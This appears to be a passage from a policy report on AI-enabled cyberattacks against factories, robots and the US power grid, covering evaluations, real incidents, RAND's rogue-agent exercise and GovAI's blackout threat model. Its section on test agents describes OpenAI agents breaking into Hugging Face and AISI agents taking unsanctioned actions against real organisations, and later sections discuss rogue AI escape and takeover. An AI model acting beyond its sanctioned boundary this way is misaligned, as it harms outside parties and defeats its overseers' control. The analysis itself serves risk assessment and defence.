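The results still need independent replication, because Booz Allen sells cyber defence, built the factory itself and chose the objectives. The company calls the results preliminary and accepts that the effects at a real plant would depend on its layout, equipment and mechanical safeguards. Moving an arm also falls far short of keeping a factory shut. Of the five links in the scenario, the tests covered access to one plant and the first moments of a failure, but not attacks on many plants at once or how long repairs would take.

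An intrusion could cause losses even if every machine still works. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical precision-parts factory whose equipment runs normally after a break-in, but whose temperature and inspection records may be false. Customers then refuse the parts because nobody can prove how the factory made them. Food producers would have the same trouble. For example, a dairy that cannot trust its record of how hot the milk got may have to throw the milk away.

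### Models working without approval

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models by having them attack simulated networks without human guidance. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one simulation, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it. AISI cautioned that the failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

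By May 2026 a newer version of the same model had become the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. Even a modest rate would be useful to an attacker who can try again. At 30%, three independent attempts would produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the owner and make the next one less likely to succeed.

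Neither AISI's test nor Booz Allen's shows what a model could do alone against a defended plant. AISI's simulated networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts inside them. Booz Allen's factory had defences, but people approved the risky steps.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. If the 4.7-month pace had continued, the length would have almost tripled between May and December 2026. AISI does not present the trend as a forecast. The measure is also becoming less useful, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and the two models already complete nearly all of the long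 tasks.

The threat an attacker poses to a factory depends on more than the strength of the AI model they use. In September 2026 Booz Allen compared how far nine American and nine Chinese models could get into a company network unaided. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen then gave the 15th-placed model an extra program that organises an attack, and it matched Claude Mythos. Booz Allen (2026) argues that testing models in isolation therefore understates the risk. If so, keeping the strongest models away from criminals protects less than one would expect from a ranking of models.

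Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security company Frenos had ten AI models plan attacks on water and power systems, using information the company supplied. The top three commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did so in 36%. That gap helps defenders somewhat, because a commercial supplier can close a hacker's account but nobody can recall a downloaded model. Some plans left out vital steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. Frenos said its study did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

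### Hackers who used AI

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is the clearest case of AI doing most of the work in a real intrusion. The hackers targeted roughly thirty organizations, including chemical manufacturers, technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, but Anthropic said they got into only a few. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few decision points in each operation. They also had to check the AI's results, because some were false, such as passwords that did not work. The hackers were after information, so the case is little evidence of whether the same agents could have shut down a chemical plant.

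Hackers in Mexico came closer to industrial equipment. In May 2026 Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems, reported an intrusion into the networks of several Mexican government organisations. According to Help Net Security, the attackers used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks, and the AI identified a management system in the water sector as a possible route to the systems that control physical equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached those systems. It also found that the AI had saved them time and made up for expertise they lacked, but had not invented any new form of attack.

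On 19 August 2026 five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written programs to prepare attacks on industrial controllers made by Siemens. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing and food and agriculture among the most targeted sectors. The agencies judged that the hackers were probably studying particular plants and practising for later disruption. They did not name the hackers or say how many targets there were. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

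In the Siemens case, AI wrote and improved programs. The agencies did not describe agents that acted alone. They were worried because people with little knowledge of industrial equipment could now produce working tools from public information, and because many controllers with old software or weak passwords were still reachable from the internet. Less than two months later, hackers exploited similar neglect in the French supermarkets.

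Several attacks in 2026 did have physical effects. Minnesota reported at least 30 incidents at water systems on 26 and 27 July. Security experts suspected Iran, but President Trump said he did not believe it was involved, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). In the six months to October, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. The table lists these attacks alongside the cases that involved AI.

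| Incident | AI's known part | Reach | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | 80–90% of the work | About 30 targets, few of them breached | None reported |
| Mexican government organisations, 2026 | Mapped networks and picked out a route | Several organisations | None reported |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Wrote programs | Not disclosed | None reported |
| US water utilities, 2026 | None | At least seven states | Lost pressure, flooding |
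| British gas-turbine plant, 2026 | None | One plant | Four days offline |
| French food businesses, 2026 | None | About 700 sites | Spoiled food, fires |

No incident in the table combines a known use of AI with a physical effect, perhaps partly because AI use is harder to detect in physical attacks. Anthropic could see what the hackers typed into its own product, but an engineer at a flooded pumping station has only the attacker's program, and a program written by AI can look much like any other. The blank entries for the last three incidents are therefore weak evidence that the attackers did not use AI.

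### Test agents that went after outsiders

People directed all the AI-assisted intrusions in the table, but nobody ordered the attacks in two other incidents, both in July 2026. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The other incident happened at AISI between 25 and 28 July. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times. The agents directed some of these actions at real people and organisations. Their attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the models had their safety filters turned off.

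The incident is some evidence that an agent already engaged in an attack may not stay within the intended boundary. It is poor evidence that a model would begin an attack nobody had asked for, because AISI had given these agents a hacking task. In Paul Nakasone's scenario, a state's agent crosses the intended boundary and then causes an outage the state never ordered. To cause the outage, the agent's attack would have to succeed, and warnings of agents seizing the internet assume repeated success. AISI's agents did not succeed, but OpenAI's agents did get into a prominent technology company.

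### What $50 a website buys

In October 2026 Reuters reported on an AI-assisted hacking campaign that tried more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 of them for about $5,000, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. The cost of breaching a website can't be used to estimate the cost of stopping a factory. It would therefore be misleading to calculate from these figures that breaking into 10,000 factories would cost $500,000, an amount many criminal gangs could afford.

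About 8% of the attempts succeeded. Hackers who try over a thousand websites can exploit whichever ones are weak, but a saboteur who wants to cause a flour shortage has to get into flour mills. If he attacked all ten mills in the earlier example with the same success rate, he would get into fewer than one on average. Stopping a single mill in that example left the country with enough flour for 400 days.

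Factories also differ from one another more than websites do. Many websites run on the same few programs, so an attack that works on one may work on hundreds, but a factory can contain machines of several brands and ages. The security company Forescout measured some of this added cost when it used Claude to adapt a known attack from one industrial controller to another model of the same brand. The work took eight and a half hours and $535.74 of AI use, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. It also needed a good deal of expert help, because the AI spent much of the time on false leads. Paying one expert $100 an hour for the whole session would have brought the total to about $1,390, or 28 times the price of a breached website.

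The cost per site would fall quickly if many sites had the same controller. Spread over 700 sites, $1,390 is about $2 each. The French refrigeration attack was probably cheap for this reason, with or without AI. The shops had similar equipment and exposed control pages, so they could be attacked in much the same way as websites. A steelworks or a sugar refinery is more likely to have its own layout, which an attacker must study before doing much harm.

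An attacker who gains access must also take several more steps to cause lasting damage. Suppose that one breach in five leads to the controllers, that the attacker stops production at one in five of those sites, and that one stoppage in four lasts more than a week. Of 100 breached companies, one would then have a long stoppage, and the campaign would have spent $5,000 to cause it. These odds are invented, and at well-protected plants they could be close to zero. According to Lohn, scholars commonly hold that cyberattacks have mostly had small and reversible effects, which also suggests that making a stoppage last is hard.

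Even so, a state or a large gang could easily afford $5,000 for a long stoppage. A thousand such stoppages would cost $5 million, less than half the ransom JBS paid in 2021. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to keep attackers from stopping a thousand factories. They are more likely to run short of people who understand the machinery, time before somebody notices them, or factories that share a weakness.

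### Attacks by 2028, and attacks already under way

The NCSC forecasts that ransomware gangs will use AI against British targets by 2028. This is fairly cautious, since state-sponsored hackers were already using AI to carry out most of an intrusion in 2025. The forecast matters to factories because ransomware has caused many of their worst stoppages. If AI agents take over the skilled work, a gang could attack more companies with the same number of people, although those people would still have to spend some time negotiating with victims.

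More ransomware alone would not cause the wider scenario. Rival gangs choose their own victims and dates, so most stoppages would fall in different weeks. The danger would grow if attacks became frequent enough to overlap, or if many gangs used similar agents that all found the same weakness in the same month.

Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, objects that talk of theoretical catastrophe distracts from attacks already under way. According to Dragos's summary of one of his talks, attackers of industrial systems mostly spied for decades, and the first reusable set of attack tools appeared in 2021. Militaries then joined in, and by 2024 so had groups armed by states. In his account, attackers now use AI to work faster. Lee's company sells protection against today's attacks, so he has a commercial reason to focus on them, but the events of 2026 support his argument, since water systems flooded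 and a power plant stopped without any known help from AI.

The disagreement makes little practical difference to a factory owner this year, because the recommended defenses would all help against a human attacker as well as an AI agent. The five agencies want companies to take controllers off the internet, install security updates and tighten access. Booz Allen also recommends keeping tested backups of the controllers' programs and practicing restoring them.

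Lee's objection matters less to people buying equipment or writing rules for it. A controller that a factory installs in 2026 may still be running in 2040, so its buyers have to consider attackers who do not exist yet.

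## RAND's exercise on AI agents that seize robots and factories

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents that nobody controls take over robots and factories around the world. The story comes closer to the full disaster scenario than any real event has, but RAND's researchers invented the attack and assumed it would succeed. The exercise is most useful as evidence of how a government might respond and what damage that response could do.

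### The attack and the players

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from abroad. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents acting without human control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

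Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. The results therefore reflect analysts' views of what a government would need at least as much as they reflect how experienced officials would act.

### China, terrorists or a runaway agent

The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter any Chinese move elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the cause was a runaway AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further. A wrong guess would be hard to undo, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking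 for its close cooperation.

The players got the answer after a week, but real investigations can take longer. France took four weeks to blame Iran for the refrigeration attack of October 2026. Rumours can also spread while investigators work. During the American outages of November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence might be responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He also said he was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. His remark about superintelligence had no serious consequences, but a similar one after 26 deaths might.

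Whoever was responsible, the players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that the attackers might have reached, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also suggested setting up a private channel to China before any crisis. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

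### How an emergency shutdown stops production

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might control or reach next, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which robots and industrial systems were most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would also need help from the private companies that own most of these machines and from the foreign manufacturers that make many of the robots. Some players suggested building a physical off switch into each machine, in case attackers had taken over its software. Two groups discussed the security and civil rights risks of putting such switches in so many products.

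A shutdown can stop production at factories the attackers never touched. In 2025, Jaguar Land Rover switched off its systems worldwide because it could not isolate individual plants. A government that cannot tell which factories are infected would face the same problem across a whole country. RAND's players expected their emergency measures to harm the economy, but did not know by how much and asked for estimates.

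In an invented example, a country's factories are all the same size, and AI agents have got into 5% of them. Each affected factory will lose ten weeks of production if nobody intervenes. The government can prevent this by closing factories for a week while engineers remove the agents.

| Government's choice | Factories that stop | Length of stoppage | National production lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | 10 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
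| Close every factory | 100% | 1 week | 1 week |
| Close only the suspect fifth | 20% | 1 week | 0.2 weeks |

Closing every factory loses twice as much production as the attack. It would be worthwhile only if the agents would otherwise stop more than 10% of factories. If engineers can narrow the suspects to a fifth of the factories, and that fifth includes all the infected ones, closing only those loses less than half as much production as doing nothing. It therefore matters a great deal that the players did not know which machines to switch off.

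The example leaves out the risk to human life, which could justify a much more expensive shutdown. It also assumes that closed factories restart on time. Some industrial processes take days to restart, and a factory that is ready may have to wait for parts from another that has not restarted.

The players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A government might therefore order its widest shutdown when it knows least about the threat. An attacker who understood this could cause a large stoppage with a fairly small attack and a believable threat of more.

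Two groups also considered what to ask of the public but did not reach agreement. Some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

One of the exercise's designers has since studied more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an AI system that has spread worldwide, threatens humanity and can survive without people to maintain its machines. A government might try to destroy its hardware by detonating nuclear weapons in space, which would send damaging electrical pulses through equipment on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering an area the size of the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings might still shield many computers, and the detonations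 could severely damage the electricity grid and lead other nuclear powers to think they were under attack.

Shutting down the internet would also disrupt essential services, and it probably would not work fully because the network has so many alternative routes. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against such a system, so the priority is to prevent its escape. His proposals are meant for a threat far worse than stopped factories, and using them against a lesser one could cause the shortages the government was trying to avoid.

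### An attack that could not fail

The researchers wrote the attack in Robot Insurgency to succeed, so running the exercise four hundred times instead of four would provide no more evidence about how likely such an attack is. RAND presents exercises like this as a way to explore a poorly understood problem and find out what decision-makers would need to know.

Some findings also follow partly from the exercise's design. The researchers hid the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked the players how they would deal with the uncertainty, so it is not surprising that the players made identifying the attacker a priority. Their difficulty with shutdowns is more informative, since they wanted to use one and found they did not know how. But RAND recruited its players from government, think tanks and universities, and a factory engineer might have known which machines a company could safely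 isolate.

RAND plans to repeat the exercise with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing the two versions could help show whether identifying the attacker quickly improves decisions, although differences between the groups of players would make the comparison less reliable.

### Amodei's warning and the replies

The exercise assumes that AI agents can spread through the world's computers within about a week. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that something similar might soon be possible. His main evidence was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices that follow an attacker's commands). He put the possible damage at hundreds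 of billions of dollars.

Amodei's warning is about what a swarm could do between March and September 2027. He was arguing for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up. He did not say that an attack was likely or explain how the takeover would work.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disputed Amodei's reading of the Hugging Face incident. He told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of their test environment was extremely lax. Gulf News reported that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

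These replies weaken the incident as evidence that AI agents have aims of their own. They are less reassuring about the damage agents could do, because another company could be just as careless with a more capable model. An agent that breaks into a factory's computers while following a badly written instruction could stop production as effectively as one with hostile aims.

Misra answered the forecast in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* by pointing out that the internet consists of many networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems. "There is no central switch to flip," he said. This is a good argument against a takeover of the entire internet, but many businesses can fail together without one, as happened when the CrowdStrike failure disabled 8.5 million computers. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company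 Doppel, said in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that he worried less about the whole internet than about an industrial disaster caused by out-of-control AI.

Computing power may be a stronger limit. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the most capable models need huge data centres, so an escaped model would have few places to copy itself to. An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked other people's devices. A swarm of AI agents also needs models and computing power, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin (he is not the Robert Lee who heads Dragos). The supplier of a commercial model could also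 cut the agents off.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, thinks agents might get around this by renting computers from a cloud company or hacking into them. The company could close the account or remove the intruders, but it would have to notice the agents first. Hijacked robots wouldn't have to run the AI model themselves, because agents in one data centre could send commands to machines in many countries.

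### Robots that share a flaw

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, an April 2025 RAND paper quoted by The Sociable, warned that robots might be "one software update or hack away" from an insurgency. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. But these robots come from competing manufacturers and work on thousands of separate factory networks, so no single known flaw would give an attacker control of them all.

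In 2026 a researcher found a serious flaw in the software of Universal Robots, whose robotic arms work alongside people in factories. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reports that an attacker on the same network could take complete control of an arm. The company released a fix, and there were no known attacks. Because the arms are not designed to be reached from the internet, an attacker would normally have to get into each factory's network first.

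Household robots provide better evidence that one flaw can expose a large fleet. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who bought two Shark robot vacuum cleaners and used access taken from one to control the other through the company's cloud service. Over 24 hours, he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region of the service. About 674,000 of them gave a reply associated with remote commands. He controlled only his own machine, so nobody knows how many others he could have controlled.

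Shark fixed the flaw in July 2026 by changing its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. A hostile employee or intruder who controlled such a service could use it to disable the machines.

Flaws in humanoid robots have spread less easily so far. In 2025 a team led by the roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches found weaknesses in the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that the robots share fixed security keys, so an attack that works on one can work on others. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more ways to take full control of the G1, one of which starts over Bluetooth.

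The security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed in August 2026 that he could take over a G1 from Bluetooth range without a password. The hacked robot could then infect another nearby, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. Such an infection keeps growing only if each hacked robot infects more than one other, on average, before somebody repairs it. It might spread through a warehouse full of G1s, but it would have trouble spreading from one university laboratory to another. Unitree has released new software that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it.

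Robot manufacturers seem slow to fix known flaws. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community launched a public database of 255 flaws specific to robots. Modern Robotics reports that attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without logging in, and that only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix. For AI software, 90% of flaws had one. The database doesn't account for how many machines have each flaw, so a flaw in a rare research robot counts as much as one in a popular factory arm.

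Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the passwords, cloud services and update systems used to control robots. The Shark case supports this. One cloud service may command hundreds of thousands of robots, so breaking into it would be faster than breaking into them one at a time.

### Charging, repair and reach

A hijacked robot still needs electricity. Unitree lists the G1's battery life as about two hours, so staff could wait behind a locked door until it stopped, if it could not reach a charger or a fresh battery. A factory arm can run as long as it has mains power, but it is usually fixed in place, and workers can move away and switch off the supply.

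To use a captured factory, AI agents would need much more than control of its robots. In most factories, people do at least some of the necessary work of delivering materials, clearing jams and replacing worn parts, and they could refuse or go home. It therefore seems unlikely that today's robots could keep the world's factories running for an AI system against human opposition.

The same limits do little to protect production, because an attacker who wants shortages only needs the robots to stop. In a car factory, cutting the power to a dangerous welding arm may save a worker's life, but it also stops the production line.

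Repairs would then limit how quickly production could resume. Engineers can reload an arm's software from a backup, if they have one, but a broken gearbox needs a new part. Suppose a manufacturer has 200 technicians and each needs two days to repair one factory's robots. Together they can repair 100 factories a day, so they would need ten days if an attack stopped 1,000 factories and 100 days if it stopped 10,000. A shortage of spare parts would make repairs take longer, as it did at the Israeli food plant in May 2026.

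## A $100 billion attack on the US power grid: the GovAI threat model

Factories, farms and offices use mostly different machines and software, but almost all of them need electricity. A long blackout over a large area is therefore one of the few single failures that could stop all three at once. In July 2026, Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a threat model of such a blackout. A threat model describes how an attacker could cause a particular harm and what they would need. The paper examines what it would take to cause $100 billion of damage and finds that the main obstacle is coordinating many different skills against many targets.

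### Why competitors cannot fill the gap

The US government counts sixteen sectors, including manufacturing and food, as critical infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that all sixteen rely on electricity.

A regional blackout stops a company's nearest competitors too, whereas other companies kept slaughtering cattle when ransomware closed JBS's beef plants in 2021. Water pumps, phone masts, petrol pumps and card terminals also fail as their batteries and generator fuel run out, so a bakery with its own generator may still have no water, flour or staff.

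Some losses would be permanent even if the power came back quickly, because birds in a poultry barn without ventilation can die within hours on a hot day.

A blackout affecting 100 million people would cover about 30% of the US population. If national food production fell by the same share for a week, the country would lose about two days' supply, which four days of stocks could in theory replace. But some of those stocks would be inside the blacked-out area, where chilled food would spoil and many shops could not open. People there could run short of food even if the country as a whole had enough. Models of worldwide crop failure are based on a far longer and wider breakdown.

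### The arithmetic of $100 billion

GovAI estimates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That implies a cost for each person:

$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) ≈ $143 per person per day

The American economy produces roughly $240 per person per day, so the estimate equals about 60% of normal output in the affected area. This is plausible because some work continues without grid power and firms make up some of the lost work later, while spoiled food and damaged equipment add to the losses.

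The blackout would total 16.8 billion person-hours (100 million people × 168 hours). In December 2015, a Russian military unit hacked into Ukraine's grid and cut power to more than 200,000 people for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). If 200,000 people each lost power for six hours, the total was 1.2 million person-hours. The American blackout would be 14,000 times as large, which is consistent with GovAI's statement that it would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. At GovAI's implied cost of about $6 per person-hour, the Ukrainian blackout would have cost about $7 million.

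### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

An accident has caused a blackout much closer to the size GovAI describes. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grid serving mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, affecting around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. The cascade of failures took about 90 seconds, Digital Substation reports. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed a combination of factors, including poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of power stations.

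Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. After a total blackout, engineers begin with a few that can start by themselves, use each to power a small island of the network, and then join the islands together. Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, although some early attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting, according to Power Peak Digest. Links to neighbouring countries also helped. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. By 07:00 Spain had restored 99.95% of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

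Even if all 60 million people affected by the Iberian blackout had been without power for 16 hours, the total would have been 960 million person-hours, less than 6% of the total in GovAI's US scenario. The blackout affected more than half as many people as the scenario requires, but it lasted only about a tenth as long. For an attacker who blacked out half of the United States, the harder part would therefore be keeping the power off for days while thousands of engineers tried to restore it.

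Spain's recovery is close to a best case, because the equipment was largely intact and nobody was trying to undo the repairs. The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, a scenario of an attack on the electricity system, expects a slower recovery, with a significant share of demand returning within a few days and full restoration taking up to seven. If power came back at a steady rate over seven days, the average customer would be without it for three and a half days. At that speed, 200 million Americans would have to lose power at the start for the damage to reach $100 billion.

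### Two ways to prolong a blackout

GovAI analyses two ways the attackers could cut power for a week. They could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and keep it going.

Damage to the grid matters because some equipment is very hard to replace. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission, are custom-made and take months to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says replacing them can take years. The United States has no capacity to make the highest-voltage ones, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026).

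Breaking this equipment by hacking is also hard. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that experts disagree about whether hackers could destroy a power station's generator. US government engineers wrecked one in a 2007 test, but they had first turned off its protective equipment. The war in Ukraine is better evidence, because Russia has some of the world's most experienced grid hackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* found that Russian cyberattacks caused only limited, short interruptions, whereas physical strikes, many of them on large transformers, brought the grid close to collapse in late 2022.

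The other route uses the grid's own safety systems. Supply and demand must match at every moment, and if the gap between them grows too large, automatic devices disconnect lines and power stations to prevent damage. Each disconnection can increase the strain elsewhere until a whole region loses power. But the same devices protect the equipment engineers need to restart the grid, and *Electric Grid Cyberattack* says operators can usually reverse such a blackout within 24 hours. When hackers blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016, crews went to the substation and restored power by hand.

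Operators might prolong a blackout if they did not understand what caused it. Reconnecting a transformer while attackers can still reach it could destroy the transformer, so a cautious engineer may wait. Jaguar Land Rover faced a similar choice in 2025 and kept its factories shut for more than five weeks.

GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either route, so an AI company cannot prevent the attack by testing its models for one dangerous skill and blocking that skill.

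### The Lloyd's and Cambridge scenario

The best-known earlier estimate comes from a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, hackers cut power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, DC, according to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*. The estimated cost ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

These figures look much higher than GovAI's, but the two blackouts are almost the same size. In the middle version of the Lloyd's scenario, malware damages fifty generators, half the power returns within three days, and 90% returns within 21. If supply recovers steadily between those dates, the average customer loses:

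(3 days × 75%) + (18 days × 30%) = 7.65 days

The 93 million people affected go without power for a combined total of about 710 million days, compared with 700 million in GovAI's scenario. The middle version costs $544 billion, of which $130 billion is direct loss to businesses and households and the rest is the wider effect on the economy over the following five years. The direct loss is about $183 per person per day without power, fairly close to GovAI's $143.

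The agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* started from the Lloyd's figures and thanked van der Merwe for his help, so he knew the earlier estimate, and it may have influenced his own.

Lloyd's had experts review the attack for plausibility but published few details, for security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether damaging fifty generators would bring down the whole eastern grid. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* calls that outcome doubtful because operators might replace the lost generation from reserves within a day.

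Insurers would cover only part of the losses. Salmon (2026), in *Codific maps five cyber paths threatening power grids*, puts insured losses in the scenario at $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion. According to Fortune (2015), Lloyd's considered the attack possible but not necessarily likely, and set it against a benchmark of 1 in 200. That benchmark is weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen, because 1 in 200 is a standard level of loss that insurers must be able to survive. Read as a yearly probability, it would mean about a 5% chance in a decade.

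### Coordinating dozens of attacks

GovAI concludes that the limiting factor is probably the ability to coordinate people with different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The attackers would need people who can break into office networks, people who know the control equipment of several manufacturers, and power engineers who can predict how the grid will react. All of them would have to work towards the same date without anyone noticing. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise expects such an attack to take months and require broad expertise.

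*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attack by a leading state on one very large American utility, which cuts off power to about a million customers. If each customer account serves two people, blacking out 100 million people would take fifty such attacks at once, unless the failures spread on their own. Starting a cascade might take far fewer attacks, though keeping the power off for a week would be harder. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions one scenario in which losing just nine transformers causes widespread outages.

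The hackers who attacked French fridges and Polish wind and solar farms reached dozens or hundreds of sites without needing such varied skills.

AI agents could make the skills needed to attack the grid much less scarce. A human specialist may know one manufacturer's controllers well and another's hardly at all, while an attacker can run many copies of a model that has some knowledge of both. POWER magazine's *Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in a system widely used in critical infrastructure. In Booz Allen's mock factory, a model did the work of several specialists in a single run.

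Long operations are harder for AI agents. The International AI Safety Report, published early in 2026, said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Part of that judgement is already out of date, because Mythos later succeeded in AISI's simulated networks. But a grid attack would require agents to keep their access to many defended networks for weeks or months.

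In an invented example, attackers must disable 50 targets on the same day, and their agents have the same independent chance of success at each target.

| Chance of success at each target | Attack 50 targets and succeed at all of them | Attack 100 targets and succeed at 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 60% | Practically zero | 98% |
| 90% | 0.5% | Practically 100% |

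A human team might not have enough people to attack 50 extra targets. AI agents could attack them with little extra effort, so moderately reliable agents could succeed where a small team of better hackers would fail.

However, each extra target makes the plot more likely to be discovered. Suppose each intrusion has a 2% chance of exposing the whole campaign before the chosen day. A campaign against 50 targets then has a 36% chance of staying secret, and one against 100 targets has only a 13% chance. Using more agents doesn't reduce this risk unless they are also harder to detect. Using copies of one model may increase it, since they are likely to behave alike and a utility that catches one can tell other utilities what to look for.

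Real targets are not independent either. Chinese manufacturers make 70 to 90% of essential grid components such as inverters, batteries and control systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory. A flaw in a widely used component could let attackers repeat one method at many sites, as in France, so they would need fewer kinds of skills. But the grid is also gaining many small generators. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) finds that an attacker would have to hit more targets on a more dispersed grid, though it does not present this as a complete solution.

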